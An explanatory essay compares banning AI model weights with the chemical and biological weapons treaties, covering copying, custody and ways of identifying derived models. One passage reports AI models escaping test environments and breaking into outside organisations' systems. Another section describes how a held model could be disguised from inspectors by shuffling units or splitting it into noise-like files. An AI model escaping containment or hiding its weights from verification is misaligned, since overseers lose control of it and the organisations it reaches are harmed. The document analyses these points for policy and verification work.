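# Banning AI model weights compared with banning chemical and biological weapons stockpiles

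## What a stockpile is and what a trained model is

A chemical weapons stockpile consists of artillery shells, rockets and steel containers filled with poison and stacked in guarded bunkers. A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a file, and the largest one that the French company Mistral has published would take up about half of a two-terabyte drive that fits in a coat pocket. Governments have banned chemical and biological weapons by treaty, and under the chemical treaty they have destroyed every stockpile they declared. Banning something that already exists means defining it, finding out who holds it, destroying it, confirming the destruction and stopping anyone from making it again. For weapons, each of those steps relied on physical properties that a file may lack, so it is less clear how far the same approach could work on existing AI models.

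### Chemical and biological weapons

A chemical agent is a toxic chemical used, or kept for use, to harm the body. Nerve agents such as sarin and tabun block an enzyme that the body needs to switch off signals from nerve to muscle, and the victim's breathing fails. Mustard agent blisters the skin and airways, and phosgene damages the lungs. A munition is a device, such as a shell, mortar round, bomb, rocket warhead or spray tank, that carries the agent to a target and spreads it there. Most munitions hold one finished agent, but a binary munition keeps two less poisonous ingredients apart and mixes them on the way to the target. Armies also keep agent in bulk, in storage tanks and drums.

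A biological agent is a microorganism or virus that causes disease, such as the anthrax bacterium or the smallpox virus. The law on biological weapons also covers toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans its members from making, holding or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. A new member has 30 days to declare its holdings to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that checks compliance. The declaration, as OPCW describes it, covers current weapons, old ones, weapons that another state abandoned on the member's territory, production and research sites, and riot control agents. The member must also submit a destruction plan listing the types and quantities that will go to each plant, the method, the cost and the completion date. A state that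 later finds more weapons must report those too. Destruction must be essentially irreversible, and inspectors stay at the plant until it is finished.

The United States, the last treaty member with a declared chemical weapons stockpile, destroyed its final munition at a plant in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed worldwide since 1997 at 72,304.34 metric tonnes. At that date, the treaty had 193 members and four countries remained outside it. Old and abandoned munitions had yet to be recovered.

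The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, is a much shorter treaty. Its members agree never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify, or weapons to deliver them. It gave its first members nine months to destroy what they held or convert it to peaceful use. It did not set up an inspectorate, and its text does not require members to declare stockpiles to an outside body.

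### Weights and training

A language model is a very long calculation. A program takes text as a list of numbers and combines it with the billions of numbers that make up the model to produce a probability for each possible next token (a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). The model's numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they determine how much each part of the input counts towards the result. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, treats the weights as the place where a model's learning is stored.

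Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training usually begins with random numbers. The program guesses the next token in a passage of real text, compares the guess with the token that actually follows, and works out for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the error smaller. Then it adjusts them all:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

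The training program repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages adjust the weights in a similar way but measure success differently. In reinforcement learning, for example, the program has the model attempt tasks, scores the attempts, and shifts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely.

Mistral's newest large model, Mistral Large 4, is a convenient example because it has open weights, meaning the company has released them for anyone to download. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that training the model took 3,800 of NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips. Mistral offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Between those dates, it ran more reinforcement learning, and it reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. This kind of training changes the values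 of the numbers in the file but not how many there are, so the file stays the same size.

The preview and the release are both checkpoints, a term that matters for any ban. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from some point during or after training. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails, and a long run can leave many of them. A backup is a copy kept in a separate place to restore from if the working copy fails. Company systems often make backups on a schedule, so a copy can exist even if nobody decided to keep that file.

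A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit code whether the file holds one sentence or a terabyte, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, but files that behave almost alike can have unrelated hashes.

An encryption key is a secret number, commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, used to turn a scrambled file back into a readable one. Without the key, a terabyte of properly encrypted weights is useless to both its owner and a thief.

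### Copying and running

Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion weights, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit link, which is ordinary equipment in a data centre, carries 10 billion bits a second and would transfer the file in 14 minutes. A household line of 100 megabits a second would take a little over 23 hours.

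Rounding each weight to 4 bits, a technique called quantization, halves both figures in theory, to 525 gigabytes and 7 minutes. Real files are larger because their makers keep some weights at higher precision and store extra numbers for scaling the rest. The sizes, memory needs and agreement rates below come from *Mistral Large 4*, a guide by Unsloth, a company that compresses models to run on smaller machines. The transfer times are calculated from the sizes.

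| Nominal bits per weight | File size | Time over a 10-gigabit link | Memory needed to run it | How often its top choice of next token matches the full model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 GB | 15 minutes | 1.2 TB | no figure |
| 4 | 605 GB | 8 minutes | 630 GB | 97.8% |
| 2 | 378 GB | 5 minutes | up to 390 GB | 95.6% |
| 1 | 233 GB | 3 minutes | 256 GB | 90.6% |

The "1-bit" file averages about 1.8 bits per weight, and how much ability it retains is uncertain. Lautier writes that no public measurement exists of how much ability is lost under the heavier compression. Unsloth does publish one for its own product, based on how often the compressed model picks the same next token as the original. This test can overstate how similar the models are, because one different choice early in a task of thousands of tokens can change everything after it. Still, a file a fifth of the original size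 that picks the same token nine times in ten is probably recognisable as the same model.

A copy of the weights on a drive does nothing until someone runs it, which also takes code that specifies the order of the calculation and software that loads the weights and passes requests through them. Both are easy to get. For example, Mistral recommends running the model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, with vLLM, a free program that installs with one command.

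The expensive part is hardware. Doing this work quickly requires graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that perform very many multiplications at once and need the weights in fast memory. Large 4's design reduces the arithmetic. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that the model contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, and uses only four of them, plus one shared expert, at each step. About 52 billion weights, 5 per cent of the total, are therefore active at a time. The design saves much less memory, because the next token may use different experts and the rest have to be available.

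Running the model therefore takes a large machine. Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four NVIDIA B200 or B300 data-centre GPUs to run the 4-bit version. According to news.at, every example in the model's documentation uses eight GPUs. A gaming computer, according to Spider's Web, has 16 to 32 gigabytes of main memory and a graphics card with somewhat more than ten gigabytes of its own.

Hardware does not always keep such models inside data centres. Engineers at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights, ran Large 4 on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about 15 tokens a second. They must have used one of the more compressed versions, because the 4-bit file would not have fitted. That speed is around eleven words a second, which is faster than most people read and adequate for one person asking questions. A job that required the model to write a million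 tokens would take more than 18 hours, and an organisation that wanted thousands of such jobs done at once would still need a data centre.

### Matter, living matter and information

The two treaties cover chemical and biological weapons, and a possible ban on models would cover AI model weights. These three things differ in what happens to the original when somebody moves, divides or loses it.

A nerve agent is a physical substance, so a stockpile of it can be measured. Moving the agent or dividing it among depots does not change the total, and an army that loses a shell must manufacture another to replace it. Use consumes the agent, and storage gradually spoils it. The OPCW lists the degradation of agents and munitions after more than half a century in storage among its concerns, because ageing shells are dangerous to handle. Inspectors can compare the quantity destroyed with the quantity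 declared to see whether any is left, which is how the OPCW can state a world total to the nearest ten kilograms. That total does not include stocks that states never declared.

Pathogens multiply, so a small sample taken from a culture can grow into a second culture and leave the first almost unchanged. A bacterium that splits every half hour has about a million descendants after ten hours, as long as the food lasts (a virus needs living cells to multiply in). A holder who loses nearly all of a stock can therefore regrow it from one viable vial, with little more than a delay, and weighing what remains reveals very little about how much the holder could grow. But organisms die if nobody keeps them frozen, dried or fed, they mutate as they reproduce, and growing them takes a laboratory and some skill. A pathogen's genome can also exist as a written record, which has more in common with a file.

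Weights are information, so they can be copied exactly. To move a weight file from one drive to another, a computer copies it to the destination and then deletes the original. If it skips the deletion, both copies remain. Every copy, including a copy of a copy, has the same hash as the original and works equally well. Weights also differ from chemical and biological weapons in how they can be divided. Half of a weight file will not normally run and is worth little by itself, but a holder can store the pieces in several places and later join them into a perfect copy of the original. A developer who loses one of five copies can still use the others, and loses the product of the training run only if every copy is lost.

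*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against treating AI like nuclear technology partly because of this difference. Nuclear weapons depend on plutonium or enriched uranium, which are scarce and which governments can withhold, whereas people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely, and trained models are software. The commentary treats advanced chips as the closest thing AI has to a controllable ingredient, but cites reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China. The argument applies only partly to chemical weapons. Many of their ingredients have everyday industrial uses, so scarcity was never the main obstacle to making them. But a tonne of sarin, like a kilogram of plutonium, can be in only one place at a time.

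An inventory can detect a stolen shell because the shell is missing, but someone who copies a weight file leaves the original in place, so only a record of the access or transfer, if the system kept one, would reveal the theft. Once weights are published, others can download them and pass them on without limit, as CFG points out. Large 4's weights have been available for download since 29 October 2026, and nobody can say how many copies exist, although the file size is known to the gigabyte.

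## Deciding what happens to models that already exist

A ban on something that already exists must specify what holders have to do with it. The chemical treaty required them to destroy their weapons, while the biological treaty also let them convert their stocks to peaceful use. Drafters of a ban on AI models have more options. The law could forbid only new models and leave existing ones in use. It could freeze existing models, letting holders keep them but not change them or pass them on. It could withdraw them from service, letting holders keep the files but forbidding anyone to run them. Or it could order holders to destroy them.

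A treaty proposed in 2025 and bills put before the US Congress and the UK Parliament in September 2026 differ on what should happen to existing models. None of these texts is law, and all of them target superintelligence, roughly AI that is much better than people at every kind of mental work.

### Leaving existing models in use

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit AI training. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 (a trillion trillion) arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between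 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using the models they already have.

Some of those models are above the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, from OpenAI, about 5 × 10^24. The treaty would prohibit training either one again but let anyone keep running them. Because both have open weights, a treaty that outlawed them would immediately put an unknown number of holders in violation. Leaving them legal avoids this, lets businesses keep tools they depend on, and gives holders little reason to hide what they have.

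Inspectors would then watch chips instead of files. They would locate large groups of AI chips, bring them into monitored facilities and check whether the owners were running existing models or training new ones. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or the equivalent, in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs a thousand trillion useful operations a second, together they would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

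The same 16 chips could run a very large model immediately. At 80 gigabytes each, they have 1.28 terabytes of memory, slightly more than Mistral Large 4 needs at 8 bits per weight. Much of the use of existing models would therefore go unmonitored. That is tolerable only if no existing model can cause a catastrophe when somebody runs it, a condition Scher and colleagues acknowledge: "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". They argue that once such a system exists, governments have to control who runs models as well as who trains them, which would take more invasive measures. They apply the same reasoning to a model that could do much of the work of AI research, because its owner could use it to find training methods that need less computing power and so get around the limits on hardware.

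They wrote this in 2025, and it is now less clear that the condition holds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic, another American developer, then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left Anthropic's models connected to the internet. These break-ins were far less serious than the catastrophe MIRI has in mind. But the models did damage simply by running, while their developers were testing them, so a drafter can't assume that every model that exists when a ban begins is safe to leave in use.

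Waiting also makes the other options harder. A company that serves a model from six data centres needs a copy of the weights in each, plus backups, and every customer who runs the model on its own machines adds another. A government that waits five years to ban a model will therefore probably have many more copies to find. If an army delays destroying its shells for that long, it still has the same shells to destroy, though in worse condition.

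An existing model also gives its holder a head start on a better one, because the holder can train it further instead of starting from scratch. Scher and colleagues count new methods for such training among the major risks to their treaty, since a developer might use them to improve a model greatly with too little computing for inspectors to notice. They would therefore restrict research into these methods and have inspectors check that the medium-sized training runs the treaty permits use only approved techniques.

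### Freezing and withdrawing

The American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would temporarily freeze some existing models. Sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, it combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on other advanced AI. The pause covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times MIRI's limit, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of material.) Models already on the market could presumably stay there in their current form.

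Inspectors could easily check a freeze of this kind on any copy they can access by recording the file's hash when the pause begins and computing it again later. A match would mean that nobody had altered that copy, but it would not show whether somebody had kept and altered a second copy elsewhere. A literal ban on modification would also stop a developer from training a dangerous ability out of a model. The same bill would have the new department supervise that kind of work, so the department would need discretion to allow it.

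A stricter freeze would put the weights in custody. The holder would encrypt the file, hand it to a custodian and delete the other copies. Several parties would each keep part of the key, so that none could open the file alone. The main advantage of custody is that a government can reverse it. Scher and colleagues intend their treaty to last only until researchers can show, over years, that they know how to make advanced AI safe. A government that expects a ban to end has a reason to keep a model it might otherwise have to train again. Investigators may also want to study a model that has done harm.

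However, custody covers only the copies that holders surrender. The vault would be an obvious target for thieves, who could copy the encrypted file without disturbing it and then try to steal the key. If the key-holders agreed to end the freeze, they could have the model running again within hours.

Withdrawal is quicker to order. If a company runs a model only on its own servers, it can stop the service and its users lose access at once. The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill contains powers to order this. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The clauses described here come from ControlAI's published draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Mondaq quotes the introduced bill's definition of superintelligence, which matches the draft almost word for word, but other clauses may have changed.

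Under the draft, the Home Secretary could send a company a suspension notice, ordering it to stop an activity or stop using particular systems. The Home Secretary would need reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaking the Act, had broken it or was likely to, and that continuing risked contributing to superintelligence. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction without any breach if a model's skill at, say, cyberattack or manipulating people had reached or was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could last up to six months and could be renewed after a review and a statement to Parliament.

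A company that obeyed either order by switching the model off would still have the weights. The draft also lets the Home Secretary issue a preservation notice, which forbids the recipient to delete or alter specified data. A company could receive a suspension notice and a preservation notice together, and would then have to stop running the model but keep the weights. This makes sense during an investigation, when a suspect might want to destroy evidence, but it also means the model could return to service as soon as someone loaded the weights onto suitable chips.

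Withdrawing a model achieves much less if its weights are open. If Mistral stopped offering Large 4 tomorrow, everyone who had downloaded it since 29 October could keep running it.

### Destruction in the two bills

The ControlAI draft requires a court that convicts someone of developing, deploying or operating superintelligence to order the forfeiture of everything relevant to the offence. This includes weights, partly trained models, training data, specialised software, hardware and "any copy, derivative, or backup". The court must then order the destruction of these items, unless it is satisfied that particular items are needed as evidence or for an investigation.

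The draft does not define "destruction." The meaning is clear enough for a server but not for weights. A court might accept ordinary deletion, which often leaves the data on the drive until something overwrites it, or it might require shredding the drive.

A bigger gap is that destruction depends on a conviction, and the draft creates no offence of possessing a superintelligent system. Suppose a company finishes training one the month before the Act comes into force and then leaves it on a drive. Storing a file is not developing, deploying or operating it, and criminal law does not normally punish conduct that was lawful at the time. The court would have nobody to convict, so it could not order destruction. An emergency direction might help, because it can require whatever other steps the minister thinks necessary and proportionate. But directions last for a stated period, which is hard to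 reconcile with permanent destruction. The chemical treaty avoids this gap by banning possession of the weapons as well as their production and use.

The American bill also appears to cover model files that nobody is running, because it would ban ownership. It would prohibit owning and funding superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it, according to *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a report from the Hong Kong news site HK01. The same prohibition would cover systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, such as evading shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

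Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, that the new department would, among other duties, "supervise the destruction of artificial superintelligence". The summary gives no further detail, which leaves open what would count as destruction and how the department would know that it had found every copy. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which according to HK01 means the loss of the right to operate, forced dissolution and the seizure of assets. Dissolving a company would not delete its files, so somebody would have to take charge of the weights, including any copies on servers that the company had rented.

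The sponsors have published two definitions of the AI covered, and whether the department would have anything to destroy at first depends on which one applies. Their summary covers AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release on introducing the bill, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both also include AI capable of disempowering humanity. It would be easier to argue that an existing model meets the summary's definition than the press release's.

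Destroying every copy of a model leaves nothing to steal, leak or switch back on. The holder would have to train the model again, which takes money and time, though less each year as training methods improve. The arguments against destruction are that a mistake cannot be undone and that partial destruction achieves little. A company that deletes nineteen of twenty copies can still do everything it could do before, although there are fewer copies to steal.

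The UK draft's exception for evidence matters more for weights than for weapons, because a single copy of the weights contains the whole model, while a shell kept as evidence is only part of a stockpile. The draft would also let inspectors copy any data on a company's premises, which might include the weights. A state that uses these powers could therefore end up holding the model it is trying to eliminate. A drafter could deal with this by requiring the state to destroy its copies once the case is over.

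Neither bill is close to passing. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day, and both went to committee. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, said the proposal was unlikely to pass in what was then a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and Yassamin Ansari, an original backer of the House bill, called for a pause and a ban to top the party's agenda from the first day. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs.

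Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new Democratic majorities are at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but they found it unclear what form AI legislation would take. President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to overcome a Senate filibuster, but he considers it much harder to get the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

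The British government has refused to support Sobel's bill and is considering narrower measures aimed at national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the ban, but the government replied that this is not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel's is a private member's bill, meaning that an individual MP introduced it rather than the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. The Commons scheduled the second reading, its first debate on the bill's principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that the bill was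 unlikely to get much further.

### Banning the making instead

Sceptics doubt that any law can ban software the way treaties ban weapons. The AI Frontiers commentary makes part of this case by contrasting scarce nuclear material with models that people can copy indefinitely. A sceptic could add that a ban on holding weapons succeeds when a state eliminates its stock and others can confirm it, but outsiders may not know how many copies of a model existed to begin with. Because holders who cheat would keep their copies, the ban could leave a dangerous model only with the people least willing to follow rules.

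The objection that weights can be copied is hard to answer for published weights. It is less convincing for a model that one company has kept on its own servers, because the number of copies is limited, the company's engineers know where most of them are, and access logs may help to trace the rest. Whether a ban can work depends more on how many copies exist than on whether copying is possible.

Drafters have mostly responded by aiming the ban at making new models. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI argues for this in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that only a worldwide prohibition on developing superintelligence would prevent the threat. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can copy like a file. Scher and colleagues add that the chips come from a concentrated supply chain, which makes new ones easier to track. In this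 respect, training a model resembles running a chemical weapons factory more closely than a finished model resembles a chemical shell.

The UK draft follows this logic. A person could commit its main offence by working towards superintelligence either intentionally or recklessly, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The offence also covers work designed to materially improve an AI system's ability to carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technologies such as weapons, so prosecutors would not have to wait until someone had built a superintelligence.

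A national ban does not stop work abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. ControlAI presents its *UK ASI Draft Bill* as a first step towards an international agreement, and a guest commentary published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, also recommends that Britain prohibit development at home and then build a coalition of states. ControlAI's draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban on developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, but again not on possessing it.

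A ban on making models has drawbacks. Better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research, which they say is normally a bad idea. The ban also wouldn't cover a dangerous model trained before it began, so the government would still have to freeze, withdraw or destroy that model.

A drafter can guard against this by banning possession from the start, even if the main effort goes into preventing new models. If no superintelligent system exists yet, nobody has to give one up to comply. Once a company has spent billions of dollars training one, it will have a strong reason to fight the ban.

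## Deciding which files count as the banned model

A ban on possession works only if holders, inspectors and courts can tell which items it covers. A laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a small sample, but every number in a model file can change without much changing what the model does. Drafters therefore have to choose whether to define the banned model by its exact contents, its descent from a particular training run, its capabilities or its intended purpose.

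### How the chemical treaty identifies a weapon

The CWC broadly defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production. Such a chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic riot control.

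Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under it, a waterworks can keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but chlorine an army keeps to fill mortar rounds is a chemical weapon.

The treaty also has three schedules, which list chemicals for routine checking. Schedule 1, for example, includes the toxins ricin and saxitoxin. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that any chemical intended for weapons use counts as a chemical weapon, so a state can't avoid the ban by inventing a poison missing from the schedules. Each component of a weapon also counts as a weapon, even when stored separately.

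These rules are practical because a laboratory can identify a chemical by its molecular structure, without knowing where it came from. If an army divides a tonne of sarin among a thousand containers, each one still holds the same molecule.

The nearest equivalent for a file is its hash, but a holder can change the hash by changing one digit of one weight. British border officers face a similar limitation when they scan phones for child abuse images. The scan looks only for files already in a police database, so it misses new images, according to the Home Office's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet*. A list of banned hashes would likewise catch only holders who had not altered the file.

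### Altered copies

Compressing a model would be enough to evade a list of banned files, because rounding the weights changes nearly every number. The 4-bit version of Mistral Large 4 still behaves much like the original, so it would be odd to ban one and allow the other. Heavier compression would eventually make the model output nonsense, but there is no particular level at which it stops being the same model. The simplest rule is to ban every compressed version, since nobody loses much by giving up a useless one.

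Further training is harder to deal with because it can make a model better, worse or different. For example, a ban on only the preview of Mistral's Large 4 would have let everyone keep the stronger final release. A ban on everything trained from the preview would also cover a version that had lost most of its other abilities after somebody specialised it for a harmless task.

Developers often store only the changes from further training in a small file called an adapter, which software combines with the original weights. The adapter does nothing by itself, and the original may be a lawful model that thousands of people have. Binary chemical munitions present the same difficulty under the chemical treaty, because their ingredients stay apart until use. Applying the treaty's approach to AI would ban the adapter and leave the original legal, except for anyone who kept it to use with the adapter.

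Merging combines two models, usually ones that share an ancestor, by averaging their weights, and the result often has some of the abilities of both. Merging two models the size of Large 4 takes about two trillion arithmetic operations, some five billion times fewer than the 10^22 at which MIRI's proposed treaty would start to require approval. A drafter would have to decide how much of a banned model a merged one may contain. The CWC has a percentage rule for a comparable problem in factories. A plant does not count as a weapons production facility if it makes a banned chemical only as an unavoidable by-product of permitted work, the chemical is no more than 3 per cent of total output, and the plant is open to declaration and inspection. A 3 per cent limit would be of little use for merged models, because abilities do not mix in proportion to weights.

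A holder can also split a model into pieces. The treaty's rule on components suggests that each piece should count even though it does not run by itself, but inspectors may be unable to recognise the pieces. For example, someone could combine the weights bit by bit with an equally long file of random numbers, then store the result and the random file in different places. The two files together restore the model exactly, but each looks like noise, so an inspector who found only one could not prove what it was. The law would therefore have to cover a person's ability to reassemble the model, which investigators would establish from records and witnesses.

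The hardest case is a student model, which learns by imitating another model's outputs. Its training starts from random weights, so none are copied from the original. It may also have a different size and design, and its maker may never have had the original file. A ban based on descent would need a very broad definition of "derivative" to include it. The chemical treaty avoids this question because it covers sarin however it is made.

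### Tracing descent

If the law does cover descendants, inspectors need a way to recognise them. With access to both files, they can compare the weights. Two models that started from separate random numbers should have almost no correlation between corresponding weights. For a million independent weights, chance alone would produce a correlation of around 0.001 in either direction. A model trained further from the original keeps the original values and adds changes to them. If the changes are unrelated to the starting values, then approximately:

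correlation = 1 / √(1 + r²)

Here r is the typical size of the changes divided by the typical size of the original weights. If the changes are a twentieth the size of the weights, the correlation is 0.999. If they are ten times the size of the weights, it is still about 0.1, which is a hundred times what would be expected by chance.

Real weights are not independent of one another, so a careful tester would not rely on that formula to decide whether a suspect model derives from the banned one. A better method uses the units, or intermediate results, in each layer of a model, whose order is arbitrary. The tester makes 999 copies of the suspect model with the units shuffled at random, then measures how closely the suspect and each copy match the banned model. If the two models are unrelated, the suspect's real order is no more likely to match best than any shuffled order, so its chance of doing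 so is 1 in 1,000. More shuffles allow a stricter test.

Because the order of a model's units is arbitrary, someone can easily disguise a stolen model by shuffling its units and adjusting the connections to match. The outputs stay identical, but the weights no longer line up with the original's. The tester then has to run the same text through both models and pair up the units that respond alike before comparing weights. Rescaling the numbers in one layer and compensating in the next can also mislead a simple comparison. Replacing whole layers with newly trained ones removes some of the evidence, though any remaining original layers may still show where the model came from.

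A positive result also doesn't show which model came first. If the banned model is a modified version of a popular open model, every other model built on that open model will look related to it. An inspector would have to subtract the open model's weights from those of both the banned model and the suspect model, then check whether the remaining changes match.

If inspectors can't obtain the suspect model's weights, they can compare its behaviour with the banned model's. They give both models the same prompts and check whether the answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. They need this baseline because models trained on similar text often agree; almost any of them will complete "the capital of France is" the same way. Unusual prompts are more informative, and a developer can plant a fingerprint by training its model to give an odd answer to a secret question. Further training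 may remove the fingerprint, and a filter on the outputs can hide it. A model trained on the banned model's outputs may also match it closely, even though none of its weights were copied.

Behavioural tests would also produce many false alarms if inspectors used them on a large scale. If a test caught 90 per cent of derivatives and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unrelated models, running it on 100,000 models that included 100 derivatives would flag 90 derivatives and 999 unrelated models. About eleven in twelve of the flagged models would therefore be false alarms. Such a test could help inspectors choose which weights to examine but could not justify a prosecution.

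In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also regard identifying which models, data and code somebody used as central to checking compliance with most AI rules. They propose monitoring chips and networks and protecting whistleblowers, but limit their study to activities that use thousands of AI chips for months. Merging two models, or training one a little further, can take far less computing than that.

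### Defining the model by what it can do

The American bill defines banned systems by their abilities rather than by descent. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, it covers systems that already have the banned abilities and any that "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. A compressed or merged model would count if it still performed well enough, and a student would count on the same terms as its teacher. The pieces of a split model would probably count too, if a court accepted them as a "system", because joining them is easy. A model trained to suppress a banned ability would probably also count if a little more training could restore it.

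The word "easily" causes trouble when the change is further training. Suppose somebody publishes an adapter that gives a lawful open model the banned abilities. Everyone who has the original can now modify it easily, so thousands of people hold a banned system without having changed their files. A better training method could have the same effect. Under this wording, a discovery elsewhere could change a model's legal status overnight, though it would not make a tank of chlorine any more poisonous.

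A statute could reduce the uncertainty by defining how much effort counts as easy. One candidate is the lower computing limit in MIRI's treaty, since modifications below it would go unmonitored. However, the most direct way to prove that a model met the test would be to modify it, which would create the banned system. A regulator might prefer to rely on experiments with weaker models, but a defendant could reasonably argue that those experiments prove nothing about the model in question.

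Ability tests have another weakness. Baker and colleagues warn that even if inspectors can verify a model's score on a risk test, someone still has to work out whether the chosen score separates safe models from dangerous ones.

### Defining it by what somebody made it for

Britain has already legislated against one kind of AI model, defined by its purpose. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating, or helping to create, child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a weight file or an adapter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

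The Home Office factsheet says that offenders take ordinary image models and train them on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The offence targets those altered models, and the factsheet says it will not criminalise AI developers. Much as the chemical treaty does with chlorine, the offence leaves the general model legal even though someone could misuse it, and bans the version adapted for abuse. Prosecutors don't have to prove which model the altered version came from. Compressing or merging it would not help a defendant if the result was still made for abuse.

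The Act also protects people who hold a file innocently. Someone who received it without asking has a defence if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, and so does someone who had no reason to suspect what it was. An internet company that unknowingly stores a user's file is not liable if it removes the file promptly once it finds out. A ban on other models would need similar defences, because people can tell little about what a model can do from its file's name and size.

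The offence did not take effect when the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* passed. Under section 255, ministers must set a starting date for England and Wales, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland set the dates for their own versions. The government's legislation website still marked all three versions as prospective in late August 2026. The first commencement regulations brought only some of the Act's provisions into force, according to the law firm DWF.

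A ban based on purpose would be harder to apply to a general system. An image model trained on abuse material has an obvious use, but a superintelligent model could help to design both medicines and weapons. The number of copies would not help to establish the purpose either. An army cannot justify holding a hundred tonnes of sarin by saying it needs to test gas masks, but one copy of a model is enough for research or for an attack.

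### Whether weights contain what they can reproduce

Courts in copyright cases have begun to consider whether a weight file contains the works used to train the model. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It went on to argue that the model was an "infringing copy" brought into the country.

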